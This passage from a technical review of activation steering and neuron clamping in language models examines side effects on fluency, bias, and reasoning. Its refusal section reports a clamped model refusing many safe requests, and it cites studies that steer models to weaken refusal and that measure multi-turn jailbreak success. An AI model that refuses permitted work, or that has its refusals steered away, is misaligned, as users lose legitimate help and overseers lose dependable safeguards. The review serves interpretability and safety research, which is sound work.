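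Their appendix describes something else, a coefficient that multiplies the feature's vector, which suggests addition. The two descriptions give different results:

| Activation before | Scaling, s = 2 | Scaling, s = −2 | Addition, s = 2 | Addition, s = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 5 | 1 |

At +2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee, whereas the unsteered model's answer was a margarita. The prompt doesn't mention coffee. If the feature was completely inactive there, scaling it would have had no effect, so the tool must have added the vector. If "drink" activated the feature slightly, the tool could have either scaled the feature or added the vector.

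Ronge and colleagues tested −2 with a prompt about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. The unsteered model continued with "100% Arabica coffee". The steered model wrote "100% natural", then described a product with vitamins and protein for people who want to gain muscle or lose weight. The text was fluent but no longer answered the question. They give no result for −1 on this prompt, so it isn't clear whether removing coffee alone would have produced the health product.

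Two of their other features show what suppression can leave behind or take away:

- A feature at layer 29 has the label "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff". At −20, a sentence about a funeral said "casket" instead of "coffin". The word disappeared and the idea stayed.
- A feature for exposure to hazards, at −10, changed advice about chemical experiments. The unsteered answer told the reader to wear protective glasses. The steered one discussed pouring and mixing chemicals and left out the glasses.

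The missing glasses are a serious off-target effect in fluent text. Steering the same feature also produced the false claim, in an answer about photography, that a faster shutter speed makes pictures blurry. The unsteered answer had made a different mistake about shutter speed, so the error can't be attributed entirely to steering.

Amplifying a feature too weakly or too strongly can produce a nearby concept instead of the intended one. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at +1, and to tennis only at +2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at +5 but hot tea at +6 and +8, and by +8 the grammar had begun to fail.

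Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. This agrees with Liu's account, in which the stream is shorter in early layers and changes made in late layers have few layers left to act through. Ronge and colleagues compared the layers by reading outputs and did not measure the difference. They also used one random seed, short outputs of 70 tokens, and a frequency penalty of 1.0, which may have hidden some repetition.

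### Why a negative setting brings in new content

Even plain removal changes what the model writes. The probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making "coffee" less likely makes other tokens more likely.

A setting below zero goes further. Suppose a neuron in a later layer has an input weight vector w, and the tool subtracts t times the feature's direction d from the stream x. The neuron then receives

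w · (x − td) = w · x − t(w · d)

If w · d is −0.5 and t is 4, suppressing the feature raises the neuron's input by 2. Suppression can therefore switch on neurons that the feature normally inhibits, and these add their own content. For a gated neuron, a negative push also imitates the neuron's own output for the concept it represents with negative activations.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) subtracted a Gemma-2-2B feature whose strongest examples were disclaimers such as "as an AI". At a coefficient of −200, about a quarter of the residual stream's norm, disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, while answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. Word variety stayed at 98% of normal, so the style changed but the text stayed intact. The sample was small, with 36 answers to three prompts at each setting.

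Amplifying a feature can also suppress the behaviour named in its label. For a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B, disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of unsteered answers, 73% at −500 and 34% at +500, where a contemplative voice replaced many of them. However, most of the text at +500 was damaged. Word variety fell to 46% of normal, although a standard check for loops and very short answers found no failures.

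Whether suppressing or amplifying does more damage also differs between models. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features together in Qwen, some recipes kept their layout but had codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of content. In Gemma, similar damage to unrelated answers appeared at a smaller coefficient when they amplified the features than when they suppressed them. They conclude that users can't reliably predict which direction will do more damage and should sweep coefficients in both.

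### Which direction to use

| Setting | Good for | Main risk | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Finding out what a neuron contributes | The neuron was inactive, or later layers need its usual value | No change, or worse answers on many topics |
| Average on ordinary text | Neurons with a steady, non-zero activation | It keeps what the reference texts share | The concept persists |
| Below zero | Concepts that survive zeroing | It activates something else | A fluent new topic or voice |
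| Fixed clamp above zero | Holding a concept at one level | It weakens the most active tokens, and at high values the text collapses | Less of the concept where it was already strong, or loops |
| Addition | Raising a neuron at every token | It overshoots where the activation was already high | A neighbouring concept, or repeated words |

Zero is the sensible first setting for a user who wants less of a concept. In one comparison, described in the section on steering vectors and prompts, zeroing neurons preserved text quality. If the concept still appears, the user can try a small negative setting on the same prompts and compare three sets of answers: unsteered, zeroed and negative. Material that appears only in the negative set probably comes from pushing the neurons below zero. The user should also check for missing content, such as a safety warning, because omissions are harder to notice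 than additions.

To amplify a concept, adding to the neuron's activation or using a one-sided clamp is safer than fixing the activation at a value within its normal range. Including test prompts where the concept is already strong helps catch cases where a fixed clamp weakens it instead.

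## Choosing how many neurons to clamp, and at which tokens

A search for "ocean" in Monitor selects a set of neurons (by default, 500 for zeroing or 50 for strengthening) and clamps them at every token of the prompt. Clamping more neurons makes the combined change to the activations larger, and clamping at more tokens applies that change in more places. Either can ruin the text at a strength that would leave it intact if only one neuron were clamped at one token.

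### What zeroing 500 neurons did to one task

Transluce's main test of zeroing a whole set of neurons used questions such as which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often picks 9.11. One suspected cause was confusion with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Transluce asked the model 1,280 such questions and zeroed 500 neurons, about 0.1% of its total.

| Neurons zeroed | Correct answers |
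|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Neurons matching "bible verses" | 76% |
| Neurons matching three concepts | 79% in Transluce's table, 77% in its text |

With 1,280 questions, a score of 55% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, so chance can't explain a rise to 76%. The discrepancy in the last row, between 79% and 77%, affects whether the two extra concepts seem to help. At 79% they would have fixed about 38 more questions, but at 77% only about 13, which is hard to tell from noise.

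Transluce cautions that the experiment doesn't prove that the concept of scripture was active in the model. The neurons might, for example, respond to any pair of numbers with a separator between them. Transluce also notes that it found the concepts by looking at the same questions it used for the test, so the gain could be smaller on new questions.

Zeroing 500 random neurons barely changed the model's accuracy on this task. This is limited evidence of safety, because guessing between two numbers would score 50%. A model that starts at 55% can drop only five points unless its answers stop making sense. Random neurons are also probably less active on these questions than the neurons Transluce chose as relevant to them, so zeroing random ones changes less. A stricter control would use random neurons whose activations are similar to those of the chosen neurons.

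The experiment didn't test fluency or other tasks. A good first check would be to ask the model which software version is newer, 9.8 or 9.11. The right answer is 9.11, but zeroing the neurons linked to reading numbers as verse references could well make the model choose 9.8.

### How the pushes add up

Suppose a tool changes k neurons at one token, and each change has the same length L. If every pair of changes has cosine ρ, the combined change has length

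L × √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

At right angles ρ is 0, and the length grows as √k. If all the changes point the same way, ρ is 1 and the length grows as k. Here are the values in multiples of one neuron's change:

| Neurons (k) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 |
| 500 | 22.4 | 160 |

Fifty neurons with a pairwise cosine of 0.1 have more than twice the combined push of fifty orthogonal neurons, even though any two of them are 84° apart and would look almost unrelated. Neurons that share a topic probably do point in slightly similar directions. Real sets also contain pairs that partly cancel, so the formula uses the average cosine over all pairs, which a user can compute from the model's weights.

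The invented neuron from the section on clamp strength had a dose ratio of about 0.06 at Monitor's default strength, measured against its coherence budget. Fifty neurons like it would reach about 0.41 if their directions were at right angles to each other, which turns the residual stream by 22°. If each pair of directions had a cosine of 0.1, they would reach about 1.0, which turns it by 45°. Liu found that random Llama neurons collapsed the text at an average ratio of 1.46, so in the second case the default strength would reach about two thirds of that average.

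This is only an illustration, because it puts all fifty neurons in one layer. Monitor's selection can come from any of the 32 layers. The stream's length differs across those layers, and earlier pushes change what the layers in between compute. Liu's collapse point also comes from pushes along one neuron's write direction, and the sum of fifty may behave differently.

Strength and set size have to be tuned together. A user who goes from 50 neurons to 500 would have to divide the strength by about 3 to keep the combined push the same length if the neurons' directions are at right angles, or by about 9 if each pair of directions has a cosine of 0.1.

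It also suggests why a tool can zero more neurons than it strengthens. If 500 neurons have activations of 0.05, zeroing them all changes the stream by 1.1 to 8 times the length of one write direction. Raising the activations of 50 neurons by 1.4 changes it by 10 to 24 times that length. These activations are invented too, and zeroing a set of neurons that is strongly active on the user's prompt would change the stream much more.

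### What a search by description brings in

A set of fixed size fills up with weaker matches once the good ones run out (see the section on default settings). Even a close match is useful only if the neuron's description is accurate. Choi and colleagues report an average correlation score of 0.61 for their descriptions, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

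Choi and colleagues also tested each neuron's description on the twenty excerpts with its highest activations and only five random ones. They noticed that a neuron can strongly influence a behaviour at activations below the top range, and its description may not apply at those lower activations.

If 90% of the fifty best matches for "ocean" concern the sea, but only 60% of the next 450 do, the full set has 315 sea neurons and 185 others. If all their pushes have equal length and lie at right angles, the sea neurons' combined push is 17.7 times one neuron's push, and the others' is 13.6 times. If the sea neurons' pushes instead have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, their combined push rises to about 101 times, while the others' stays at 13.6. Mislabelled neurons are therefore less of a problem when their pushes point in unrelated directions than when they point in similar ones, as they would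 if the search collected many neurons for ships' names.

Searching by description also misses relevant neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One has a label about words ending in "un", so a search for "Austin", "Texas" or "capital cities" would probably miss it.

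Choosing neurons by their activity avoids relying on labels, but it can also select the wrong ones, because a neuron can respond to a concept without controlling it. Liu ranked 301,056 neurons in Llama by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless requests. The top fifty included all six neurons that Liu had already confirmed as affecting refusal. But the top-ranked neuron couldn't control refusal at any dose that kept the text coherent, and none of eighteen further candidates passed all of Liu's tests. Thirteen collapsed the text or worked only with the wrong sign, and the other five changed the wording of a refusal without producing usable content. A larger set includes more neurons that only respond to the concept.

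### Small sets that control a behaviour

A user can instead pick neurons by their influence on the answer. Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford, did this for subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs of sentences, such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the effect that a small change in its activation would have on the model's preference between the two verbs. They calculated this effect after replacing the model's curved functions with straight-line approximations.

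They then kept the k highest-scoring neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activations. Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The result is

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model, m_kept from the model with only the chosen neurons intact, and m_none from the model with every neuron at its average. If these were 4.0, 3.6 and 0, the chosen neurons would preserve 90% of the preference.

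About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. In the reverse test, which is closer to what a user does when deactivating neurons, setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. The 200 are about 0.04% of the model's neurons, less than half the share that Monitor zeroes by default. The number of different neurons may be even smaller, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two.

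Grammatical agreement is a narrow choice between two verb forms, and the sentences follow fixed templates, so a broad concept such as the sea could well need more neurons. The measure also covers only the two verbs, so a set of neurons could score perfectly and still disturb the rest of the text.

Their capital-city example used much smaller sets. For the question about Dallas, automatic tracing found 257 influential neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups of two to six. They multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's most likely next token for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, produced the capitals of other states.

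Changing even one neuron can be enough to make a model answer incorrectly. The researchers tested a neuron in layer 23 whose label describes the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on fifty questions about state capitals. At the right setting, most answers switched from the capital to the state, so "Austin" became "Texas".

Arora and colleagues chose the scaling factor for each group themselves, so the results show what a small set can do, not what it does at a typical setting. Scaling also leaves inactive neurons unchanged, while Monitor's clamp would switch them on. Choosing neurons by influence score can also work badly. When Liu ranked neurons in Qwen2.5-3B by an ordinary gradient, the top twenty included none of four known refusal neurons, and fifteen of the twenty had no effect. Arora and colleagues use a modified gradient,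 and Liu doesn't extend the criticism to every gradient method. With either method, the user still has to clamp the high-scoring neurons to find out what effect they have.

### What a larger set adds

Few studies vary the number of units while holding everything else fixed. Those that do mostly find that the first few units have the largest effect. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) steered models to decline ambiguous questions. In one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 52.0% of the questions when three units were steered and 58.2% when a hundred were.

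The result was different for Gemma 7B, where steering one unit produced 11.6% and steering all of them produced 56.8%, so a small set was far from enough. The units in this study are entries of a layer's hidden vector, a different kind of neuron from Monitor's. The comparison between steering few units and many may carry over to Monitor, but the percentages shouldn't be used to choose k.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models to answer in a chosen language, tested a method that selects neurons specific to each language. Increasing the share of neurons from 1% to 5% (about 4,600 to 23,000, if the percentages refer to all of Llama's MLP neurons) improved the results only slightly. Activating the chosen language's neurons while deactivating those of other languages worked better than activation alone, so a user with a large set may gain more from activating some of its neurons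 and deactivating others than from adding more.

The damage doesn't level off in the same way. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked units by how strongly they reacted to noise in the model's input, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table shows their results for units inside the MLP:

| Model | None | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
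|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.2 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 307 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 498 |

These units are the two factors in the activation formula, the gate g · z and the input u · z. Setting either to zero makes the neuron's activation zero, so this is practically the same as zeroing neurons in Monitor. Perplexity rose 37-fold in the largest of the three models, although Qin and colleagues call the damage mild and put it at no more than one order of magnitude.

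Going from 10 to 100 units had little effect in any of the three models, but going from 100 to 1,000 did severe damage in the two Llama models. Monitor's 500 is between 100 and 1,000, but it applies to a larger model with neurons chosen by topic, so the table doesn't establish a safe number for Monitor. Still, a user who has tested 100 neurons can't assume that 1,000 will be only a little worse.

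Random sets did much less harm. When Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random units in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, perplexity, averaged over ten trials, rose only gradually. This agrees with Transluce's random control and extends the result from one task to ordinary text, at least in much larger models.

The study's best-known result concerns a handful of units that destroy a model when zeroed together. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct there are four:

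| Units zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Any one | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any three | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 386,563 |

In most of the 21 models that Qin and colleagues tested, such units are mainly entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Monitor clamps the neurons that feed into those entries, so zeroing one neuron doesn't delete an entry. But the pattern still matters for testing a set of neurons. If a user splits 500 neurons into five groups of 100 and finds that clamping each group alone is harmless, clamping all 500 can still be harmful, because one group may have compensated for the loss of another. Only testing the whole set at its final strength can rule this out.

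### Clamping at chosen tokens

Monitor lets a user restrict a clamp to particular tokens. In Transluce's example, the user gives two characters, Alice and Bob, different animals by strengthening neurons for fish at one name and neurons for birds at the other. If both sets were strengthened across the whole prompt, each name would carry both animals, and the clamp would not indicate which animal belonged to which character. With separate tokens, later layers can attend to either name and retrieve only the animal assigned to it. This single demonstration doesn't show how reliably the method works with other names or concepts.

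Clamping at fewer tokens may also help keep the text coherent. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They found a direction in the residual stream that shifts this choice. They steered the model either by adding the vector at every token in layers 20, 22 and 24, or by clamping the stream's component along the vector at only the last token in layer 22.

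| Intervention | Setting | Probability of cooperating | Continuation of eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.38 | "Please respond with your answer. I" |
| Addition at every token | −20 | 0.04 | One non-Latin token repeated |
| Addition at every token | −5 | 0.01 | Readable |
| Addition at every token | +10 | 0.82 | "BUT BE HUB CO" |
| Addition at every token | +40 | 0.95 | One non-Latin token repeated |
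| Clamp at the last token | −30 | 0.00 | ". My (r)response: (" |
| Clamp at the last token | +30 | 0.93 | "Please make a decision, and we" |

The clamp moved the decision across nearly its whole range while the text stayed largely intact. The researchers call the text "fluent", which slightly overstates its quality because a stray "(r)" appears at −30. Addition at every token already spoiled the text at +10.

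Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the difference to the choice of tokens, because adding the vector at every token disturbs the model's record of the entire prompt. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in the number of layers and in the operation. The pushes are at least similar in size in one pair of rows. Three additions of 10 move the last token's stream up to 30 units along the vector by layer 24, and the clamp at +30 does about the same if the original component was small. A cleaner test would compare the same clamp in the same layer at the last token and at all tokens. Eight tokens are also too few to reveal repetition that develops slowly, and the experiment covers one model and one direction, not a set of neurons.

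The table gives probabilities for only the two action words, rescaled to add up to 1, so a multiple-choice score can stay high even when the model can no longer generate coherent text. At +40, "Cooperate" has a much higher probability than "Defect", but the model generates only one repeated token.

Clamping at one token also depends more on choosing the right direction. When the researchers extracted the vector again from new prompts, the result was nearly at right angles to the first. Both vectors could shift the decision when added at every token in three layers, but the new one barely worked when clamped at the last token, with the probability of cooperating no higher than 0.51 at +30. Strong steering at every token can therefore make a poorly chosen direction look effective. A user who has found a promising set of neurons can check it by clamping them only at the token where the model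 decides.

### Steering only some of the reply

Clamping at one token is enough to steer a single decision, but an answer with sea imagery throughout may need clamping at more tokens. If the user extends the clamp to the reply, any odd word the model writes becomes part of the input for the words that follow.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tests a compromise in which each token is steered with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.25, about 50 tokens in a 200-token reply would be steered. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic text, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens and were worst near full coverage.

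Steering fewer tokens also weakens the effect, and the best steering strength tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell. Reducing toxicity required steering a smaller share of tokens than giving the text an emotion, perhaps because avoiding a toxic word matters at only a few points in a sentence, while a mood has to be present throughout.

Choosing tokens at random is crude. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) fixes the expected share of tokens to steer and proposes two rules for selecting them. The first steers the tokens whose residual stream points least along the steering direction. This resembles the one-sided clamp, since it leaves a token alone if the concept is already strong there. The second rule also tracks how well the text so far has matched the direction, giving older tokens less weight, and steers more often when the text has drifted away from it.

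Both rules require reading the stream during generation, so they are better suited to users who write code than to those using a slider. In Monitor, the practical choice is which prompt tokens to clamp. For a question about eggs, a user could compare clamping at the word "egg", at the last token of the question, and across the full prompt, all at the same strength. If the narrowest clamp already makes the answer mention the sea, clamping more tokens only adds risk.

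## Changes in unrelated behaviour while the text stays fluent

A clamp can change the facts a model states, its opinions or its willingness to answer on topics the user didn't mean to affect, even while the text stays fluent. Anthropic ran the first systematic test of this in October 2024, a few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 of the SAE features that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, most with labels about social bias or politics. It ran every test on every feature, so it could detect unintended changes. MMLU and PubMedQA (questions about medical research) measured general ability. BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) measured nine kinds of social bias, and other multiple-choice questions covered abortion and immigration.

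The researchers tried nine steering factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy largely held between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, and PubMedQA accuracy followed much the same pattern. The same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. Its limits are approximate because the nine factors were widely spaced. The post doesn't define the unit, but it refers to Templeton and colleagues' paper for the method, so a factor of 5 probably means five times a feature's highest observed activation. If so, the Golden Gate Bridge setting of 10 was well outside the range.

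Even within the range, a change in behaviour can be hard to notice because the text stays fluent. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives the model's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and". The unsteered model offered several endings, most with "she" and one with "he". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it gave a single ending with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead.

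The bias and opinion tests found larger changes of this kind:

| Feature | What the test measured | Change from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |

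The opinion figures seem to be in percentage points, because Anthropic describes a fall from 25% to almost 0 as a 25% decrease. So the gender feature affected age bias slightly more than gender bias, and the anti-abortion feature changed immigration answers more than five times as much as the immigration feature did.

The immigration feature's weak effect isn't so surprising, because the appendix gives its full label as immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, and many questions about immigration have nothing to do with jobs. The estimates are also noisy because they rest on only ten answers per question, so 3.9% may not differ from zero.

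Broad side effects can also be beneficial. Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising "multiple perspectives" from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without much change in accuracy. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

The result for a "political neutrality" feature is less clear. The feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutral, but if each question had two options, a model that ignored the question would also score 50%.

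Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of behaviour and that 29 features are a tiny sample from millions. Anthropic also applied the steering to the user's question, so some answers may have changed because the model interpreted the question differently. The 29 features and 11 kinds of bias make 319 combinations, and the post highlights the most striking ones, so these examples show that large off-target effects happen but not how often.

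### Why unrelated answers change

Researchers and labelling programs usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name doesn't establish what happens when a tool forces the feature on. Anthropic's gender feature, for example, is active in discussions of gender bias, which include both texts that criticise stereotypes and texts that repeat them. Users therefore can't tell from the name whether strengthening the feature will reduce or increase bias.

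Overlapping directions are a second cause. Duan approximates the effect of a small push on a later feature j as

change in feature j ≈ α × (sⱼ · d)

where α is the strength, d is the steered feature's direction, and sⱼ is the vector that describes how feature j responds to small changes in the stream. If α is 1 and both vectors have length 1, an angle of 87° between them gives a change of 0.052. That is just enough for Duan to count feature j as moved, although two directions 87° apart look practically unrelated. A model has thousands of later features, so a single push can move many of them slightly.

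*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares yielding to a user with changing an answer for good reason. The two behaviours shared components and had similar steering directions, so suppressing one often suppressed the other. The conflict was milder in models and datasets with less overlap. However, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery could each be steered in three models with minimal effects on the other two behaviours. Related behaviours therefore don't always change together, and a user has to test each pair.

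A third cause is that some concepts occur together in the training data. Anthropic suspects that such correlations underlie the link between abortion and immigration, and its experiments with plain prompts support this. A prompt describing the model as generally opposed to abortion led it to select anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a prompt describing it as generally supportive of abortion rights. These experiments didn't edit activations, so the model itself must connect the two topics, presumably because many writers hold both opinions. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since a prompt *strongly* in favour of abortion rights gave 41%.

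A better SAE might separate two directions that overlap by accident, but it probably wouldn't remove a correlation that the model learned from its training text.

### Strengthening refusal and losing arithmetic

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests. They took a response in which the model refused to write a manual for a Molotov cocktail and listed the features active in at least two of its tokens, which came to fewer than a hundred. They then clamped candidates from this list to a value of 12, tested them on 250 questions, and kept feature 22373, which increased refusals most consistently.

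The main tests clamped this feature to 10 and 12. These numbers are raw SAE activations, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's factors.

| Measure | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
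| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school maths) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping at 10 increased refusals of unsafe requests, as the researchers intended, but it also made the model refuse two in five safe requests from Wild Guard and lowered its MMLU score by about ten points. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 was not worthwhile, because refusals of unsafe requests rose by only about 5 points, while refusals of safe requests rose by 28 points and the school maths score fell by 34.

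The model gave more wrong answers in every MMLU category, including mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower accuracy. The model also chose option C far more often than the other letters, which suggests that at least some answers had become guesses.

To test whether refusal was causing the loss of accuracy, the researchers strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy could fall even further. In one reply, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

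The philosophy result makes it hard to argue that refusal is specially entangled with general ability, a possibility the paper's abstract also raises. The size of the push alone may explain the losses. Steering along random directions can also lower accuracy by about ten points, as described in the section on measurement. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test a random direction of the same length, so we can't separate the two explanations using their data.

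The choice of layer may have made the off-target effects worse. They steered after the sixth layer because their SAE trained best there, but Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tends to be chaotic. The SAE was also small, with 24,576 features compared with 34 million in Anthropic's, so each feature may have covered more than one concept.

A smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar outcome. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests rose from 60% to 80%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 59% on MMLU and from 79% to 61% on GSM8K. The published table gives 60.65% for both GSM8K accuracy and refusals of safe XSTest prompts, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

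In Phi-3 Mini, replies most often began to change only at clamps above 10, but benchmark scores had already dropped by 10. Anthropic's range therefore doesn't guarantee a safe setting for every feature.

### How common the side effects are

Later studies have measured more behaviours at once. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered to weaken refusal or to reduce hallucination or bias, then measured the results on 18 datasets. Their summary of side effects is

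entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

taken over all datasets outside the target area. Squaring prevents a gain on one test from cancelling a loss on another. If two scores went up and down by 10 points, the ordinary average change would be 0, but the entanglement would be 10.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2%, so a user who checked only reasoning would have missed these changes.

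O'Brien and colleagues found large losses in reasoning, which seem to conflict with this result. The difference is probably because Siu and colleagues rejected strong settings in advance. For ordinary instructions, they calculated the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. They discarded any setting whose average divergence exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

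They also tried conditional steering, which acts only on prompts whose activations resemble a reference. For refusal, it reduced side effects and was almost as effective. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so the tool steered when it shouldn't have.

Ong and colleagues give the best estimate of how often steering one behaviour changes another. For each steered behaviour, they found the range of strengths that kept the text intact, then generated replies within that range, about 128,000 per model in total. A judging model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 affected behaviours for each one steered.

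The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. At these gentler strengths, the choice of direction therefore mattered far more than the act of steering itself. Steering some behaviours also had far fewer off-target effects than steering others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

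Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern also includes how much the model explains or volunteers. A judging model produced these scores, and human raters reproduced its ordering for only four of fifteen main behaviours. The overall pattern seems more trustworthy than the result for any single pair.

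Steering can have even more off-target effects in specialised models. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) sorted steering results by whether the generated report changed as intended, in other ways, or both. The report did not visibly change in about 35% of cases, and in 27.4% the intended change came with unintended ones. Steering produced more unintended changes than intended ones. Features with large off-target effects when steered positively also tended to have them when steered negatively (rank correlation 0.71), so switching the sign may not avoid the problem.

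Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct feature associated with descriptions of AI capabilities, using a steering vector about 29% as long as the residual stream vector. Vocabulary about AI capabilities then appeared in 50–80% of answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres. Word variety was slightly above normal, and 83% of the answers passed a strict repetition check, so a tool that checked only for loops would have reported no problem.

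### Predicting side effects before steering

A tool could warn users before they moved a slider if a feature's ordinary statistics predicted its side effects. Duan tested whether these statistics predict stability (whether steering has the same effect in different texts) and collateral spread (how many later features steering changes), using 300 SAE features in each of four models.

The predictors included how often each feature is active, which other features are active with it, its decoder crowding, and its direct-logit footprint. Decoder crowding is the average overlap between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours. The direct-logit footprint is how strongly the direction would change the next-token scores if it went straight to the model's output.

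Duan trained a simple linear model on some features and used it to rank others. Without activation strength as an input, the model's rankings correlated with the measured rankings at 0.40 to 0.59 for signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features moved, where 1 is a perfect match. Frequency or activation strength alone predicted the rankings less well in all four models.

No single statistic worked in every model. Decoder crowding was best in GPT-2-small. The direct-logit footprint was the best predictor of collateral in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, while in Gemma-2-2B the length of the vector that detects the feature was best for signed stability. Some of these statistics may partly reflect the size of the effect, since a larger push moves more features.

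In a more practical test of whether the predictions help someone choose between features, Duan ranked unseen ones as likely to be clean or messy, then steered both groups on new texts. The table gives the main comparison for each model, and an asterisk marks differences that were significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per effect, clean vs messy |
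|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 vs 0.538* | 3.49 vs 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803* | 0.68 vs 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.433 vs 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.209 vs 0.281* |

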